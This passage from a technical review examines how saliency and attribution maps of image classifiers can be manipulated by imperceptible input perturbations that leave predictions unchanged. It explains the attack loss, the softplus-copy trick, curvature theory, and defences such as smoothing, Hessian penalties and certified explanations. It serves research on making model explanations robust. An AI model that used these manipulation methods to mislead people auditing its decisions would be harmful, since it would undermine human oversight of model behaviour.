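To change a map without changing the output, an attacker needs a direction that affects the gradient but not the score. For each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between the direction that changes the map fastest and the direction that changes the prediction score fastest. They used a softplus version of their network, retrained from the ReLU weights, that matched the ReLU network's accuracy of 73%. They present the angles as a histogram and describe the two directions as orthogonal.

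The angle between the gradient and the input direction that changes it fastest is zero in the single-unit model $q(w\cdot x)$, but it can be large in a two-layer network. If the hidden units have perpendicular weight vectors, the direction that changes the gradient fastest lies along one unit's weight vector, while the gradient is a weighted sum of all the weight vectors. With 100 units that contribute equally, the cosine of the angle is $1/\sqrt{100}$, so the angle is about 84 degrees.

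The direction $v$ that changes the gradient fastest is an eigenvector of the input Hessian, so $Hv = \mu v$. If $v$ is also perpendicular to the gradient, it lies in the tangent space of the level set, and the projection $P$ leaves it unchanged. Then $v$ is a principal direction, with a curvature of size $|\mu|/\|\nabla g\|$, and the function's strongest bending turns the gradient instead of only changing its length. The right angle is therefore good evidence against $q(w\cdot x)$ as a model of real networks.

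We can't infer the size of $\mu$ from the angles, though, so they don't measure curvature. They are also less surprising than they look, because CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 input values, and the angle between two random directions in that many dimensions is typically within about one degree of a right angle.

### Reproducing a chosen map

Dombrowski and colleagues wrote the attacker's two main aims into a single loss:

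$$\mathcal{L} = \|h(x_{\text{adv}}) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x_{\text{adv}}) - g(x)\|^2.$$

Here $h(x_{\text{adv}})$ is the manipulated image's map, $h^t$ is the target map, and $g$ denotes the outputs for all classes. The left-hand term penalises differences from the target map, the right-hand term penalises changes in the output, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. Gradient descent adjusts the image to reduce the loss. The loss does not penalise visible perturbations, but the descent starts from the original image, and the researchers checked afterwards that the two images were still very similar.

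They ran the attack on 100 images for each of six explanation methods, using the classifier VGG-16. Besides the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, the methods were:

- guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it carries the gradient back through the network;
- pattern attribution, which multiplies the weights by learned patterns before doing the same kind of backward pass;
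- layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output's score among the units of each earlier layer in turn.

In each run, the target was the map of another, randomly chosen photograph. In one run, a picture of a dog was given the map of a cat. For all six methods, the manipulated maps closely resembled their targets on every similarity measure. No predicted label changed, and the median change in the vector of class probabilities was about 0.001. The gradient attack worked about as well on ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121, and an attack on LRP also succeeded on CIFAR-10.

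Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that explanations can be manipulated "arbitrarily". Most of their evidence is narrower, because the targets were maps that the same method had produced for other natural photographs. Their most striking example goes further, using an image of the sentence "this explanation was manipulated" as the target.

### Why the attack uses a softplus copy

Gradient descent needs the input Hessian to bring a gradient map closer to its target. In a ReLU network, this Hessian is zero away from the kinks, so the loss term that measures the mismatch between the map and its target has zero gradient there, however large the mismatch.

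Both teams solved this by computing the attack on a copy of the network that has the same weights but uses softplus instead of ReLU. They then tested the finished image on the original ReLU network. Unlike the original network's Hessian, the copy's Hessian contains information about nearby kinks.

A small $\beta$ spreads the kinks widely, but it also makes the copy's maps differ from the original's. Dombrowski and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 10 to 100 during most attacks, which helped slightly but wasn't essential. For DenseNet-121 they raised it from 30 to 300, because at lower values the copy's maps didn't resemble the original's.

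The test on the original ReLU network checks whether the attacks only exploit a quirk of the copy. That network also produced the manipulated maps, so its own gradient must differ between the two images.

### How much curvature a successful attack needs

The attacks on gradient maps use the Hessian of the softplus copy of the network, so their success fits the curvature account. But neither team measured curvature for individual images, and a successful attack may require only a modest amount of it.

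Suppose an attacker changes every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 8 intensity steps and turns the gradient by 90 degrees. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, each value changes by about 0.031, which gives a Euclidean distance of 12.2 over all 150,528 values. A level set that curved evenly, like a circle with a radius of 8.6, would turn the gradient by 90 degrees over that distance. Its curvature would be only 0.12, compared with a peak of 2,500 in the ripple example. A perturbation one tenth as large would need ten times the curvature, which is still only 1.2.

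A useful curvature explanation should predict which images are easier to attack. Katende (2026), in *A Unified Matrix-Spectral Framework for Stability and Interpretability in Deep Learning*, ran a similar test on handwritten digits and CIFAR images. For each image, Katende compared the change in the gradient under small random perturbations with summary measures of the network's Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of all its outputs. The correlations were weak and varied between random seeds. This isn't much evidence against the curvature account, because a linear network can have any Jacobian and its gradient still never changes. The perturbations were also random, so the result may not carry over to attacks.

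Mehrpanah and colleagues linked the stability of gradient maps to the input Hessian, but they compared networks trained in different ways, which can differ in more than curvature. Paiton and colleagues measured principal curvatures at decision boundaries near 50 CIFAR-10 test images and found both positive and negative curvature at every boundary point. This shows that researchers can measure curvature for individual images, at least for networks of that size, but Paiton and colleagues didn't test any explanations.

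None of these studies measures curvature and attack success on the same images. A direct test would compute the principal curvatures of the level set through each image, attack all the images with the same limit on the perturbation, and check whether saliency maps are easier to manipulate where the level set is more curved.

### Maps that are not gradients

The curvature theorem covers only the gradient, yet Dombrowski and colleagues also succeeded with LRP. In most layers, their version of LRP gives unit $i$ the score

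$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ji}^+}{\sum_k x_k w_{jk}^+}\,R_j,$$

where $x_i$ is the unit's activation, $w_{ji}^+$ is its weight to unit $j$ in the next layer if that weight is positive (and zero otherwise), and $R_j$ is the score of unit $j$. Each unit's score goes to its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions.

These scores can change even if the level sets are flat. For $g = x_1 + x_2$, the formula divides the credit equally at $(0.5, 0.5)$ and 60 to 40 at $(0.6, 0.4)$, although the output is 1 and the gradient is the same at both points. But the scores in this example change only about as fast as the input. For an invisible change to the input to replace a dog's map with a cat's, something in the deep network has to amplify its effect on the scores.

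That amplification doesn't have to come from curvature. A small change to the image can produce large changes in hidden activations, and the LRP formula uses those activations directly. Dombrowski and colleagues note that the LRP rules don't explicitly depend on the second derivative of the activation function, and raising $\beta$ gradually didn't speed up the attack on LRP. They expect a result like their theorem to hold for LRP and similar methods but leave the proof to future work, so curvature remains a plausible but unproven explanation of the LRP attacks.

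A recent attack on CLIP, a family of models that match images with text, has an even weaker connection to curvature. CLIP represents the whole image as one vector and each patch as its own vector. It classifies an image by comparing the whole-image vector with vectors for the class names. One kind of heatmap is made by comparing the patch vectors with a text vector instead. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) perturbs images to move this heatmap. In one example, CLIP still recognised a bench while the heatmap shifted towards the background.

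This heatmap is one of the network's outputs, so an attacker needs only first derivatives to change it. The attacker looks for a perturbation that changes the patch vectors but barely changes the prediction. Even a linear model allows such a perturbation if it has more input pixels than outputs to hold fixed. Curvature might make the attack on CLIP easier, but the attack doesn't require it in principle.

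The attack also had mixed results. On ImageNet, the overlap between the top patches before and after the attack (shared patches divided by all patches in either set) was 0.45 to 0.55. Roughly 62% to 71% of the top patches therefore stayed the same, while class probabilities changed by at most 0.004. On Flickr30k, another photograph collection, about 84% to 93% stayed. When Babadi and Karimipour removed the part of the loss that targets the heatmap, the overlap fell from 0.79 to 0.72, so the heatmap moved more without it. They call this shift negligible, but it leaves some doubt about how much their targeting achieves.

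Attention weights, which many people use to explain transformers, are another exception. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that input curvature does not govern how robust these maps are. Standard attention weights add up to 1. Whatever the network's curvature, an attacker has little room to move them if the layer's attention can't become very concentrated, and much more if it can focus on a single position.

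Attackers can also change gradient maps without computing any derivatives themselves. *eXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) attacked saliency maps, integrated gradients and a variant of DeepLIFT using only a model's predictions and explanations. The method finds the class that the model ranks second for an image, picks a photograph that the model confidently assigns to that class, and faintly mixes the photograph's most important pixels into the original. This one-step attack changed the explanations more than random noise of similar strength did, and it worked better on a vision transformer than on ResNet-18.

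The attack is practical, but it provides little evidence about curvature. Adding parts of a cat to a picture of a dog gives the model some real evidence for "cat", so the map may change partly because the content of the image changed. Pesce and colleagues also measure change in the map as the total absolute difference between the scores, divided by the original total. By that measure, doubling every score counts as a 100% change, even though the pixels' relative importance stays the same.

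### Whether the method or the network is fragile

Ghorbani and colleagues blame the network for fragile maps. In their view the map is accurate both before and after the perturbation, so it has to change when the network's sensitivity does. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) likewise holds that an explanation of an overly sensitive model can't be both faithful and robust.

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, tested whether a model's reasoning can change while its answer stays the same. They built a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative in two stages. The first stage selects about 20% of the words, and the second decides from those words alone. The selected words therefore show what the decision used, without an attribution method. The researchers then replaced up to 10% of each review's words with similar ones. For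 31.8% of the reviews, they found a version with the same predicted label for which the model selected entirely different words, even when they counted synonyms as the same word.

This is good evidence that the same label doesn't imply the same reasoning. However, a model that must either keep or discard each word may switch more abruptly than an ordinary network. Requiring only the label to stay the same also leaves more room for the reasoning to change. Ju and colleagues point out that a two-class model that reasoned at random would still repeat its label half the time. The attacks by Dombrowski and colleagues met a much stricter condition, because they kept all the class probabilities nearly constant.

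The main reply, from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, is that an explanation must stay roughly constant near an input to be valid there. In one of their examples, a classifier gave a photograph of a bull mastiff a probability of 0.7308 for that breed and an almost identical photograph 0.7307, but the saliency maps were remarkably different. Either map, taken as an explanation of why the model recognises bull mastiffs, would fail for a nearly identical picture.

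They also say that the right standard depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer debugging a model may want a map that includes every odd sensitivity. Someone who wants to understand the subject the model was trained on needs the features that the model uses consistently, so the explanation may have to be more stable than the model itself. Ghorbani and colleagues also warn that if a doctor uses a saliency map to choose where to take a biopsy, a fragile map could be a security risk, even if the diagnosis is correct.

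The ripple function $g = x + 0.01\sin(500y)$ shows how both sides can be right. Its gradient at $y = 0$ is $(1, 5)$. Extrapolating linearly from this gradient, raising $y$ by 0.1 would raise the output by 0.5, but changing $y$ alone can't change the output by more than 0.01 from its value at $y = 0$. The gradient is correct, but it is very misleading for a user who wants to know what would happen if a feature changed noticeably.

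In this example, how easily the explanation can be manipulated also depends on how the gradient is summarised, not only on the network. The gradient averaged over one full ripple, a distance of just 0.013, is $(1, 0)$ wherever the averaging starts. This average is stable, even though the gradient at a single point of the same curved function is easy to manipulate.

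## What happens when curvature is lowered

If curvature makes saliency maps easy to manipulate, lowering it should make manipulation harder. Some researchers smooth the function only while computing the explanation, and others train a smoother network. Maps became more stable in nearly all of these experiments, but many tested the maps against random noise rather than an attacker, and every method changed something besides curvature.

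### Smoothing only the explanation

Dombrowski and colleagues proposed β-smoothing in the same paper as their attack. The ReLU network still makes the prediction, but a copy with the same weights, and softplus in place of ReLU, produces the explanation map. The copy uses a $\beta$ of about 1, compared with 10 to 100 in most of the attacks, and this smaller value lowers Theorem 1's upper bound on how much the map can change.

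SmoothGrad, an older method, adds random noise $\epsilon_i$ to the image, typically 10 to 50 times, and averages the gradients:

$$h(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla g(x-\epsilon_i).$$

Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the two methods are equivalent for a single unit, $g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)$. Its gradient is $w$ if $w\cdot x$ is positive and zero if it is negative, so the average gradient over many noisy copies of the input is $w$ times the probability that $w\cdot x$ is positive after the noise is added. If the noise along $w$ follows a logistic distribution, which is close to normal, this probability is exactly the slope of a softplus function. Averaging over noise with a standard deviation of about $1.8/\beta$ then gives the same map as replacing ReLU with softplus of sharpness $\beta/\|w\|$.

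A single unit has flat level sets, so both methods only rescale its map. The theorem shows they agree, but it doesn't show that either prevents steering. The earlier network with two ReLU units is more informative, since its gradient turned 90 degrees across two kinks 0.014 apart. With softplus and $\beta = 1$, the slope of each unit stays close to 0.5 over that stretch, so the gradient turns only about 0.3 degrees. There is no such theorem for deep networks, but Dombrowski and colleagues found that the two methods produce similar-looking maps that are much less noisy than the plain gradient.

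They first tested β-smoothing on images they had already manipulated. As they lowered $\beta$, the maps moved away from the attacker's target and back towards the original maps. This worked for all the explanation methods they considered, and adding more noise in SmoothGrad had the same effect. But they had designed those images to manipulate the unsmoothed maps, so the test is weak evidence of how well the defence works against an attacker who knows about it.

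### An attacker who knows about the smoothing

Dombrowski and colleagues also ran 100 targeted attacks directly on the smoothed maps. These attacks mostly ended further from their targets than attacks on ordinary maps, even though they changed the images by at least a comparable amount. SmoothGrad and β-smoothing protected the maps about equally well, but β-smoothing takes much less computation because it needs only one forward and one backward pass.

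A softplus copy with a small $\beta$ has a useful Hessian everywhere, so the attacks on β-smoothed maps didn't fail for lack of a gradient to follow. However, most of them ran for 500 steps or fewer, compared with 1,500 for most attacks on ordinary maps. Most also used a lower learning rate. A longer attack might have come closer to the target, perhaps with a more visible change to the image.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran a larger test in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*. They attacked each explanation method directly on 500 images from CIFAR-10, 500 from a flower dataset and 1,000 from ImageNet, changing each pixel by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 intensity steps. SmoothGrad and a variant that averages over uniform noise withstood the attacks better than plain gradients and integrated gradients on most measures, especially on ImageNet.

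They also tested whether an attack on one kind of map carries over to others. For 200 ImageNet photographs, they computed perturbations against the plain gradient and measured how many of the top 1,000 pixels stayed the same in each of the four maps. Averaged over perturbation sizes, the overlap was about 24% for the plain gradient, 34% for integrated gradients, 47% for SmoothGrad and 51% for the uniform-noise variant. Smoothing roughly doubled the overlap, but about half of the top pixels still changed.

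### Four ways to train a smoother network

Smoothing the explanation does not change the network's curvature. Four studies changed the training instead. Dombrowski and colleagues (2020) combined weight decay, softplus activations and a penalty on the input Hessian. Wang and colleagues penalised the largest eigenvalue of an input Hessian. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, redesigned the network's layers. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, combined adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify deliberately perturbed images correctly, with a blurring step inside the network.

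| Study | Quantity lowered | Network and data | Accuracy before and after | How the maps were tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dombrowski and colleagues (2020) | Frobenius norm of the input Hessian | small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 85.6% to 85.6% with the Hessian penalty alone | random noise |
| Wang and colleagues | largest eigenvalue of the loss's input Hessian, approximated | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | no significant loss | deliberate attacks |
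| Srinivas and colleagues | Hessian norm divided by gradient length | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 77.4% to 77.3% | random noise |
| Bhusal and colleagues | sensitivity of predictions; they did not measure curvature | three image datasets, including CIFAR-10 | 90.9% to 80.8% on CIFAR-10 | noise and other small perturbations |

### Penalising the whole Hessian

Dombrowski and colleagues added the squared Hessian norm to the ordinary training loss $\mathcal{L}_0$:

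$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_0 + \zeta\sum_{x}\|H(x)\|_F^2,$$

where the sum runs over training images and $\zeta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Computing $H$ exactly would take one backward pass for each of the 3,072 input values of a CIFAR-10 image. They estimated its norm from a random vector $v$ with independent standard normal entries instead. The products $v_jv_k$ average 0 when $j\neq k$ and 1 when $j=k$, so

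$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Hv\|^2 = \sum_{i,j}H_{ij}^2 = \|H\|_F^2.$$

The vector $Hv$ is the gradient of the single number $v\cdot\nabla g$, so computing it takes only one extra backward pass. Like the attacks, the penalty needs softplus activations so that the Hessian is usable.

A single random vector estimated the Hessian's norm with an error of only about 6%, which suggests that strong curvature is not confined to a few directions. If the Hessian had only ten directions of curvature, all equally curved, the error would typically be nearly 20%. If 6% is the typical error for one image, the curvature must be spread over roughly a hundred directions or more. Curvature spread this widely would help explain how attackers can reproduce detailed maps, although the error is only indirect evidence of it.

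Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every training step, and a small $\beta$ lower the theoretical limit on the Hessian. To test all three remedies, Dombrowski and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and compared each image's maps before and after. The table shows networks with similar accuracy, and its last column gives the average Pearson correlation between the two maps for noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range.

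| Weight decay | Activation | Hessian penalty $\zeta$ | Accuracy | Average weight norm | Hessian norm | Map correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | ReLU | none | 85.8% | 30.8 | not defined at kinks | 0.32 |
| 0.005 | ReLU | none | 86.1% | 4.8 | not defined at kinks | 0.62 |
| none | softplus, $\beta=10$ | none | 85.6% | 30.0 | 504 | 0.34 |
| none | softplus, $\beta=1$ | none | 85.6% | 27.8 | 59 | 0.61 |
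| none | softplus, $\beta=10$ | $10^{-5}$ | 85.6% | 20.6 | 8.5 | 0.84 |
| 0.005 | softplus, $\beta=5$ | none | 85.4% | 4.8 | 7.5 | 0.64 |
| 0.0005 | softplus, $\beta=10$ | $10^{-5}$ | 87.6% | 10.0 | 7.3 | 0.83 |

The Hessian penalty provides the best evidence for the curvature account. For networks with $\beta = 10$ and no weight decay, it reduced the Hessian norm from 504 to 8.5 and raised the correlation from 0.34 to 0.84, with almost no change in accuracy. The weight norm fell by about a third, far less than the Hessian norm. With mild weight decay and $\beta = 10$, strengthening the penalty by raising $\zeta$ from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-2}$ increased the correlation from 0.83 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 87.6% to 82.7%.

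However, the Hessian norm alone doesn't predict how stable the maps are. Two networks in the table have norms of 7.5 and 8.5 and nearly equal accuracy, but their correlations are 0.64 and 0.84. The less stable network has strong weight decay, which probably shortened its gradients as well as shrinking its Hessian, and shorter gradients change direction more easily. Dombrowski and colleagues don't report gradient lengths, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

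### Why random noise is a weak test

Random noise mostly misses the directions that an attacker would choose. If the Hessian $H$ is roughly constant near an image, a random step of length $s$ typically changes the gradient by $s\|H\|_F/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of input values. An attacker can step in the most curved direction and change the gradient by $s$ times the Hessian's largest eigenvalue in absolute value. For CIFAR-10, where $\sqrt d$ is about 55, the attacker's step changes the gradient about 55 times as much as random noise of the same length if all the curvature lies in one direction, and by the same amount if the curvature is equal in every direction.

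An explanation method whose maps are stable under noise may still be easy to manipulate. In the 2020 tests, LRP maps of the unprotected network had a correlation of 0.91 under noise, compared with 0.32 for plain gradients. Combining all the remedies raised the correlation to 0.98 for LRP and 0.73 for plain gradients. But the targeted attacks of 2019, on different networks, also succeeded against LRP.

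Softplus and the Hessian penalty helped less against salt-and-pepper noise, which turns a few pixels fully black or white, than against other noise. The penalty acts on the Hessian at the training images, so it may have less effect once pixels change this much.

A small Frobenius norm of the Hessian should in principle help against attackers too, because the Hessian's largest eigenvalue can't exceed it. But the 2020 paper includes no targeted attacks on the retrained networks, so it doesn't show how well those networks resist them.

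### Penalising the largest eigenvalue

Wang and colleagues retrained networks with a penalty on the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian of the training loss, because this eigenvalue limits how far any small step can change the gradient. They then attacked the networks on 500 CIFAR-10 images, using a top-$k$ attack with $k=20$ and the targeted attack that also holds the output nearly constant. The penalised network had much more stable maps than an ordinarily trained one on nearly every measure and for every explanation method they tried. It did about as well as adversarial training, and sometimes better. A penalty designed for integrated gradients protected the maps best, but it took much longer to train and reduced accuracy more.

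These results are stronger than those of noise tests, but it is less clear that curvature explains them. The network used ReLU, so Wang and colleagues approximated the Hessian of the loss by

$$\tilde H = W\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right)W^\top,$$

where $p$ is the vector of class probabilities and $W$ contains the gradients of the class scores before they become probabilities. The formula contains only first derivatives of the network, so it leaves out the kinks that turn the gradient of a ReLU network. Shrinking the gradients in $W$ is enough to lower the penalty.

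The two-class case is especially revealing. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the gradients of the two class scores, the formula becomes

$$\tilde H = p_1p_2\,(w_1-w_2)(w_1-w_2)^\top.$$

This matrix acts only along $w_1-w_2$, the direction in which the probabilities change fastest, so it contributes nothing to level-set curvature, as with the single-unit model $q(w\cdot x)$. With the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the matrix can also act in other directions, so the penalty covers some level-set curvature. Even so, part of the penalty's benefit may come from smaller gradients or different learned features.

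### Lowering curvature without shrinking gradients

Srinivas and colleagues use a measure of curvature that shrinking the gradients can't lower. They divide the size of the Hessian by the length of the gradient:

$$C_f(x) = \frac{\|\nabla^2 f(x)\|_2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2+\varepsilon}.$$

Here $f$ is the loss, the Hessian's norm $\|\cdot\|_2$ is its largest absolute eigenvalue, and the tiny constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. For a correctly classified image, the loss depends only on the probability of the predicted class, so the loss and that probability have the same level sets. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, no principal curvature of those level sets can exceed $C_f$.

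Instead of computing a Hessian during training, they limit how much each layer can stretch or bend its input. They replace ReLU with a shifted softplus that passes through zero:

$$s_0(z;\beta) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1+e^{\beta z}}{2}.$$

As $\beta$ approaches zero, this version of softplus approaches the straight line $z/2$, whereas ordinary softplus grows without limit. Training adjusts $\beta$ separately in each layer and penalises large values, so a layer's activation is curved only if the curvature improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. Other changes limit how much the convolutional and normalisation layers can magnify their inputs.

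Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 in several ways on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The last column of the table shows accuracy after an attack that tried to change the prediction by altering each image by a distance of at most 0.1.

| Training | Gradient length | Hessian size | Normalised curvature | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 19.7 | 6,062 | 271 | 77.4% | 37.6% |
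| low-curvature layers | 22.0 | 1,144 | 70 | 77.3% | 39.7% |
| penalty on gradient length | 8.9 | 777 | 89 | 77.2% | 61.1% |
| both | 9.9 | 154 | 25 | 77.3% | 63.4% |
| softplus and weight decay | 18.1 | 1,053 | 70 | 77.4% | 38.0% |
| adversarial training | 8.0 | 501 | 64 | 77.0% | 64.7% |

The low-curvature layers reduced normalised curvature by about three quarters, while the gradients became slightly longer. This shows that training can lower curvature without shrinking the gradient, and with almost no loss of accuracy. When Srinivas and colleagues added random noise, the relative change in the gradient was about a tenth as large for low-curvature models as for standard ones. The network that combined both methods had about one eleventh of the standard network's normalised curvature, so the gain in stability is about as large as the theory predicts.

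However, the noise was extremely faint, with a length between 0.001 and 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the strongest noise changed a typical input value by less than half an intensity step out of 255, while the attacks by Wang and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16 steps. Srinivas and colleagues did run deliberate attacks, but these targeted predictions rather than explanations.

Those attacks show that stable explanations and stable predictions can have different causes. In the table, the low-curvature layers alone barely protected the predictions, while the penalty on gradient length protected them well. A short gradient makes a prediction hard to change, but the gradient's direction can still change quickly. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* surveys earlier work and concludes, by contrast, that explanation robustness is directly tied to model robustness.

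The gradient penalty also lowered curvature, which Srinivas and colleagues had not expected. They suggest this happened because part of the loss's Hessian depends directly on the gradients of the class scores, as in the approximation that Wang and colleagues used. Gradient penalties and curvature penalties therefore overlap, so the success of either defence doesn't by itself identify the cause.

### Adversarial training with blurred feature maps

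Bhusal and colleagues compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with feature-map smoothing. Their smoothing block blurs each feature map, a grid of activations inside an image network, with a small Gaussian filter. It then mixes the blurred maps and adds the result to the original maps. They expected this to reduce curvature but didn't measure curvature. Because the block keeps the original maps, sharp variations can still pass through, so the blur may not make the whole network smoother.

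Both kinds of adversarial training reduced accuracy. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 70.8% with adversarial training alone and to 66.6% when smoothing was added. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, it fell from 89.9% to about 80% with either method.

Adversarial training made the maps more similar before and after Gaussian noise, and smoothing increased the similarity further. But Bhusal and colleagues also measured how much a map changes relative to the change in the class scores. This ratio is more relevant to manipulation, because an attacker wants to change the map a lot and the output only a little. By this measure, adversarial training made the maps less stable on all three datasets. For plain gradients on Fashion-MNIST, the ratio rose from 11.03 to 13.12, and smoothing lowered it only to 11.77. In their main results, the smoothed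 networks were never more stable by this measure than the ordinary ones, for either plain or integrated gradients.

The rise in this ratio doesn't necessarily mean that the maps were easier to steer. Adversarial training makes the class scores change less, and dividing by a smaller change gives a larger ratio even if the maps change no more. The measure also divides each pixel's change by its original score, so pixels with scores near zero can dominate, and adversarial training leaves more pixels near zero because it concentrates the scores on fewer of them. An attack that holds the class scores fixed and aims for a chosen map would test manipulability more directly, but Bhusal and colleagues didn't run one.

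Sixty-five graduate students also rated their trust in the maps on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rose from 2.02 for ordinary training to 3.08 for adversarial training and 3.14 with smoothing. The students evidently trusted clearer maps more, but their ratings don't show whether the maps describe the network correctly or resist manipulation.

### What else the remedies change

The low-curvature layers show that curvature can be lowered without making gradients smaller, and the Hessian penalty worked without a large fall in weight norms. A change in what the network learned is harder to rule out. A retrained network may rely on different parts of the image, and some features may be more stable than others for reasons other than curvature. For example, Bhusal and colleagues cite earlier evidence that adversarially trained networks rely more on shape. Smoothing only the explanation avoids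 this problem because the weights stay the same, but the map then describes a different function.

The stability of a feature ranking also depends on the gaps between scores. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) argues that minimising the Hessian norm alone is not enough to keep the ranking stable. If each score can change by 0.02, two pixels with scores of 0.50 and 0.49 can swap places, but two with scores of 0.50 and 0.30 can't. The paper proposes training for larger gaps between important and unimportant features as well as a smaller Hessian, and *Robust Ranking Explanations* (2023) makes the same case. Two networks with equal curvature can therefore differ in top-$k$ overlap after an attack, which complicates comparisons based on that measure.

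### Stable maps and faithful maps

A map that never changes is impossible to manipulate, but it explains nothing about the network. More moderate smoothing can also misrepresent the network. In the network with two ReLU units, just before the first kink, the exact gradient gives both inputs equal credit, while the β-smoothed map gives almost all the credit to $x_1$. The smoothed map is wrong about how the deployed network responds to very small input changes, though it may be the better guide for changes many times larger than needed to cross both kinks.

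Dombrowski and colleagues saw the same drift in deep networks. As they lowered $\beta$, the maps looked less like the original network's gradients and more like LRP and guided backpropagation maps. Wang and colleagues proved that SmoothGrad computes the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model, so it explains the blurred model, while users receive predictions from the original. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025), Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues call the resulting distortion an "explanation gap" and measure it for several methods.

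Some smoothing can nevertheless make explanations more faithful. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* reports an experiment on handwritten digits that varied the smoothing radius of SmoothGrad from 0.1 to 2.0. As the radius grew, the maps became steadily less sensitive to changes in the input, while their infidelity, the error in using them to predict how the output responds to perturbations, first fell and then rose. A moderate radius therefore improved both stability and faithfulness, but increasing it further improved only stability.

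Retraining avoids the mismatch between the map and the model, because the map is still the exact gradient of the network that makes the predictions. In the same digit experiments, an adversarially trained network had lower sensitivity and infidelity for every explanation method tested. When Bhusal and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels and measured the effect on the output, their smoothed networks did about as well as the adversarially trained ones. But retraining doesn't make the old network's explanations more trustworthy, so it doesn't help someone who needs to audit a model already in use.

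Smoothing an explanation also risks hiding real changes in a model's reasoning. When the text classifier of Ju and colleagues switched to relying on entirely different words, an explanation that stayed constant would have been robust but false. Making the network itself smoother may reduce how often it switches, but smoothing only the explanation just makes the switch harder to see.

### Guarantees against any attack

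Experiments can test only the attacks that someone has tried, whereas a certificate proves that no perturbation up to a certain size can change a map by more than a stated amount. Wang and colleagues proved one for SmoothGrad. If the model's output never exceeds $F$ in absolute value and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, moving the input by a distance $s$ changes the map by at most $2Fs/\sigma^2$. This bound holds however curved the original network is, because averaging over noise limits the curvature of the blurred function.

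The guarantee covers only very small perturbations. The gradient of the blurred function can't be longer than about $0.8F/\sigma$, so two maps can never differ by more than $1.6F/\sigma$, and the guarantee adds nothing once $s$ exceeds $0.8\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is a tenth of the pixel range and the image has 150,528 input values, a perturbation of that size is equivalent to changing every value by about 0.05 intensity steps. Ghorbani and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8 steps.

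Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, certify the set of top pixels instead of the exact scores. Their certificates for a rescaled version of SmoothGrad were too weak to guarantee anything. They got useful certificates on ImageNet with Sparsified SmoothGrad, which marks the highest-scoring pixels (for example, the top tenth) in each noisy copy of the image and averages the marks. A pixel's final score is then the share of noisy copies in which it was marked. With normally distributed noise, this share can change only gradually as the image changes. If it is 90% for one image, it is at least 78% for any other image whose distance from the first is at most half the noise's standard deviation.

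*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) extends this approach to individual pixels and to three families of attribution methods, including LRP. In one example, the certified top 5% of pixels in an LRP map mark a fish's eye, while larger percentages cover more of the fish. These certificates work even for methods that the curvature theorem doesn't cover, because the protection comes from the averaging rather than the network's shape. They can therefore protect an explanation without showing whether curvature made it vulnerable.

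## Attribution to neurons and attention heads

Scores for neurons and attention heads also contain gradients, so in principle a small change to the input could steer them, as it steers saliency maps. But the relevant derivatives are different, and there is much less evidence than for saliency maps. Researchers have measured how inaccurate these scores are and how much they vary between prompts. But it appears that no one has published an experiment that steers such a score by slightly changing the input being explained while holding the output fixed.

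### How an input change reaches a neuron's gradient

We can split a network in two at one layer. The earlier layers turn the input $x$ into activations $a(x)$, and the later layers turn those activations into an output $M(a)$. The gradient $\nabla_a M$ has one entry per neuron.

A small input change $d$ changes the activations by about $Jd$, where the upstream Jacobian $J$ contains the first derivatives of the activations with respect to the input. The neuron gradient then changes by

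$$\nabla_a M(a(x+d)) - \nabla_a M(a(x)) \approx H_{aa}Jd,$$

where the downstream Hessian $H_{aa}$ contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to the activations. To first order, the output stays fixed if $\nabla_a M\cdot Jd = 0$.

Only curvature after the cut appears in this formula. The earlier layers affect the result through $J$, which determines how far and in which directions the activations move. If the output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, $M = w\cdot a$, then $H_{aa}$ is zero and each neuron's gradient is its fixed weight. No input can change that gradient, even if the earlier layers make the saliency map easy to manipulate.

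Most modern networks don't divide so neatly. In a transformer, skip connections carry information past each attention head, so the output depends on the head's activation $a$ and on a signal $r(x)$ that bypasses it. The head's gradient changes by about

$$H_{aa}Jd + H_{ar}Rd,$$

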